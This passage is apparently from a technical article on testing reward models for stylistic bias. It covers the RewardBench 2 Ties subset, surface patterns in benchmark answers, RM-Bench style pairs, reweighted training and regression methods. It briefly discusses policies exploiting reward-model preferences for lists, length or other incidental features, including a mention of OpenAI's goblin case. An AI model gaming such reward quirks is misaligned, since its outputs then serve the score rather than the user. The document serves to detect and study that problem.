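|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Correct | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Green | Correct | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Violet | Correct | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Indigo | Correct | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Pink | Wrong | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Brown | Wrong | −0.9 | −0.4 |

Both models would score perfectly on accuracy, since each ranks all four correct answers above both wrong ones. Model 1 also meets the second condition, because its correct answers span 0.3 points and the lowest of them is 2.4 points above pink. Model 2 fails the second condition because its correct answers span 2.2 points, while indigo is only 0.3 above pink. In Bradley–Terry terms, Model 2 predicts that people choose red over indigo 90% of the time but indigo over pink only 57% of the time.

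Model 1 passes, but its scores can still make a policy favour one correct colour, because the second condition compares two gaps and doesn't limit the spread itself. Suppose a policy starts out naming the four correct colours equally often. Under the formula for the best policy, training on Model 1's scores with β = 0.5 would make it say red 33% of the time and indigo 18%. With β = 0.1, it would say red 64% of the time and indigo 3%. A developer should therefore also check the spread divided by β. This check is still too lenient for standard GRPO, which enlarges any remaining spread when all the sampled answers are correct.

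One-word answers like these differ mainly in how familiar the word is, so the subset is better suited to detecting a preference for typical answers than a preference for lists or length.

### Results on Ties

The model with the highest average in Malik and colleagues' results was far from the best on Ties, where nine of the other 20 models they list did better. The table shows some of these results, which cover models from 2025 or earlier, followed by Peng and colleagues' 2026 model.

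| Model | Average of all six parts | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| BiArbiter's base model | 72.6 | 87.2 |
| BiArbiter after fine-tuning | 71.9 | 78.8 |

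BiArbiter's average hardly moved because gains in areas such as safety made up for most of the loss on Ties. Small differences on Ties mean little because it has only 102 prompts. If the score were the share of prompts passed, a score of 80 would have a standard error of about four points.

Comparing AI judges with reward models is also difficult. When Malik and colleagues had judges rate each answer from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several answers the same rating. Equal ratings help when all of those answers are correct, but not when one is wrong. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves the subset out because it doesn't fit an evaluation in which each prompt has one winner and three losers.

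Training choices can greatly change the Ties score. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two preference datasets, separately and combined. The best model scored 62.4 on Ties with one dataset, 56.0 with the other, and 87.6 with both. Other base models gained much less from combining the datasets. Another reward model, trained at the highest learning rate they tried, scored 40.3 on Ties after one pass through the data and 31.1 after three.

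A reward model's low score on Ties may not lower the benchmark results of the policy trained against it. The policy trained against the reward model that scored 31.1 on Ties averaged 60.2 on nine benchmarks, while a policy trained against one that scored 62.8 averaged 59.8. Such benchmarks mostly grade answers one at a time, so a policy that always says "red" would lose no points.

### Surface patterns inside the Ties subset

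A reward model may also score well on Ties for the wrong reason. In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2 for surface patterns that separate chosen answers from rejected ones. GPT-4o proposed the patterns without seeing which answers were correct, and wrote each as a short rule that a computer can check. The researchers kept the patterns that were significantly more common among either correct or wrong answers, both in one part of the data and in a second, held-out part.

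They found 195 such patterns in Ties, more than in any other part of the benchmark. Of the answers with a bulleted list of fewer than ten words, 56% were correct. The reported odds ratio of 4.35 implies that about 23% of the other answers were correct. Of the answers much longer than the prompt, 84% were wrong, and the odds ratio of 2.0 implies that about 72% of the others were wrong.

Ravuru and Srivastava connect the length pattern with reward models' well-known tendency to favor long answers, but that tendency would lower a model's score on this subset, where longer answers are more likely to be wrong. A model that penalized length would do better.

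The figure of 195 probably exaggerates the problem. One of the patterns is naming a Harry Potter house, which is presumably just the correct answer to a question about Hogwarts. The statistical test also treats every answer as independent, although many respond to the same prompt. Answers to one prompt can end up in both parts of the data, so a quirk of a few prompts could pass the second check as easily as the first.

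No reward model could do well on Ties through these patterns alone. The first condition requires it to score every correct answer to a prompt above every wrong one, and 44% of the short bulleted lists are wrong. But a preference for short lists could widen the gap between correct and wrong answers, which would help a model meet the second condition. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a model scores equally good answers similarly. Ravuru and Srivastava analysed only the dataset, so the size of this effect on actual reward models is unknown. A developer could measure it by putting all the answers to a prompt into the same form, such as one word without a bullet, and scoring them again.

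### Changing one feature and keeping the content

A pattern can exist in the data without a model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, use the patterns in their data. GPT-4o edited texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct category, a second model checked the edits, and the researchers measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, nine influenced the classifier BERT and six influenced a newer one, RoBERTa. One pattern influenced neither, although its odds ratio in the data was 10, but it was rare and the test had only 27 usable edits. In film reviews, none of the 13 patterns they could test had an effect.

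The equivalent test for a reward model is to change one feature of an answer and subtract the original's score from the new version's. For the bicycle pair, the shift is the reward margin between the bulleted and prose answers. The developer repeats this for a few hundred prompts and reports the average shift and how much it varies. The variation matters because a reward model could favour lists in recipes and penalise them in letters of condolence, with an average near zero. Counting how often the list wins, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did, shows the direction of the preference but not its size.

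The rewrites need checking. A human reviewer looked at 100 edits that had passed Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic check and found that 94 had kept the correct category. A language model that turns prose into a list may also polish the wording, and the reward model may respond to the polish. The developer can reduce this problem by having the same language model turn the list back into prose and comparing the list with that second prose version, since both will contain the rewriter's habits.

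RM-Bench rewrites both correct and incorrect answers. *Patterning in Practice* explains that each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In Normal pairs, both answers have the same style. In Easy pairs, the correct answer is the more detailed or more formatted one, and in Hard pairs, the incorrect answer is. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three kinds of pairs.

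The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset, and it did nothing of the kind.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1 |

With ordinary training, style changed the model's accuracy by 45 percentage points, and the model did worse than guessing when style favored the wrong answer. One answer is better in each of these pairs, but a developer can make ties from the same material by comparing the model's scores for the same correct answer in plain text and in Markdown.

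### Reweighting the training pairs

The lower two rows of the table come from a method that keeps every pair and every label but makes some pairs count for more in training. To choose the weights, the researchers estimate how giving a pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. They look at many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If the copies that do better on a given training pair also tend to do better on the Hard pairs, more weight on that pair should help with the Hard pairs. The estimate is

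χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the loss on one group of test pairs, ℓ is the loss on the training pair, L is the average loss on all training pairs, and Cov is the covariance across the altered copies. A negative χ means that extra weight on the pair should lower the test loss. The researchers then set a target, which is to do worse on Easy and better on Hard, calculate the weights that should achieve it, and train the reward model again.

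This cut the difference between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. Accuracy fell by 14 points on Easy and rose by 14 on Hard, as you would expect if the model relied less on a cue that helps on Easy pairs and hurts on Hard ones. Accuracy on Normal pairs fell slightly, so there is no sign that the model became better at judging content.

The weights were aimed at RM-Bench itself, so part of the gain on that test comes from fitting to it. On RewardBench 2, a more independent check, the score fell by 1.4 points. The first version also became much worse at judging answers to safety-related prompts that deserve a reply. The researchers traced this to a small group of training pairs. The version with fifteen targets, which treats each subject area separately, avoided some of these losses on RM-Bench but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

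Weights calculated for the 9B model also worked for the 2B and 27B Gemma models, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that they reflect something about the pairs rather than one particular model. An alternative method, SteerRM, adjusts a trained reward model's internal features without retraining it. Its main configuration raised a different model's accuracy on Hard by 10.3 points.

Neither method requires knowing whether the bias came from ties or from rater errors. But a reward model that resists length and formatting biases may still give equally good answers different scores. *Patterning in Practice* describes the Skywork-Reward-V2 models as state of the art at resisting these biases, yet the four that Malik and colleagues list score between 67.4 and 81.2 on Ties.

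### Looking for what high-scoring answers share

Rewriting answers to test a feature requires the developer to already suspect that feature. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular feature can have the policy write many answers to the same prompts and see what the high-scoring ones have in common. OpenAI's comparison of rewards in the goblin case was a simple version of this.

A regression can test many features at once:

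r = a + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + error.

Here r is an answer's score, a is a separate baseline for each prompt, and each f is a feature such as the presence of a list or the number of words. The baseline keeps prompts whose answers all score high from distorting the result. If graders first remove the answers that are better or worse than the rest, the weights measure, in units of reward, what the reward model adds for incidental features.

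Suppose the developer has 16 equally good answers to each of 200 prompts, half of the answers contain lists, and scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the list weight is then about 0.035, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a bonus of 0.1. At β = 0.1, that bonus would multiply the odds of a list by 2.7. Detecting a bonus of 0.2 in raters' labels takes about 780 tied pairs, whereas testing the reward model only requires people to judge the quality of the answers.

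Comparing several reward models can help when nobody has graded the answers. Malik and colleagues took answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank them. An answer's quality doesn't depend on which reward model scores it, yet each family of reward models ranked answers from its own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did. The difference persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, so raters are not the only source of a reward model's stylistic preferences.

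If answers with lists also tend to have bold headings, the developer still needs to test rewritten answers to find out which of the two raises the reward.

### What a pass leaves untested

Passing the test shows only that the reward model ignores the features the developer varied, on the kinds of prompts the developer used. Testing it on rewrites that add and remove lists would not have revealed the goblins. A reward model that scores red and indigo alike may still give very different scores to two equally good pages of advice on buying a bicycle. It might also reward a feature only in combination with another, such as bullets with bold type, and a test that changes one feature at a time would miss this.

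During training, the policy may also start to write answers unlike any in the original test, so the developer should repeat the tests on answers saved at several points.

Those answers can also reveal features that nobody suspected. The developer can count every word, phrase and type of formatting in the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts before and after training. Rewrites can then test the ones that increased most. This works only for features that a computer can count. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the same limit in their search, which cannot detect preferences for a topic or a general style.
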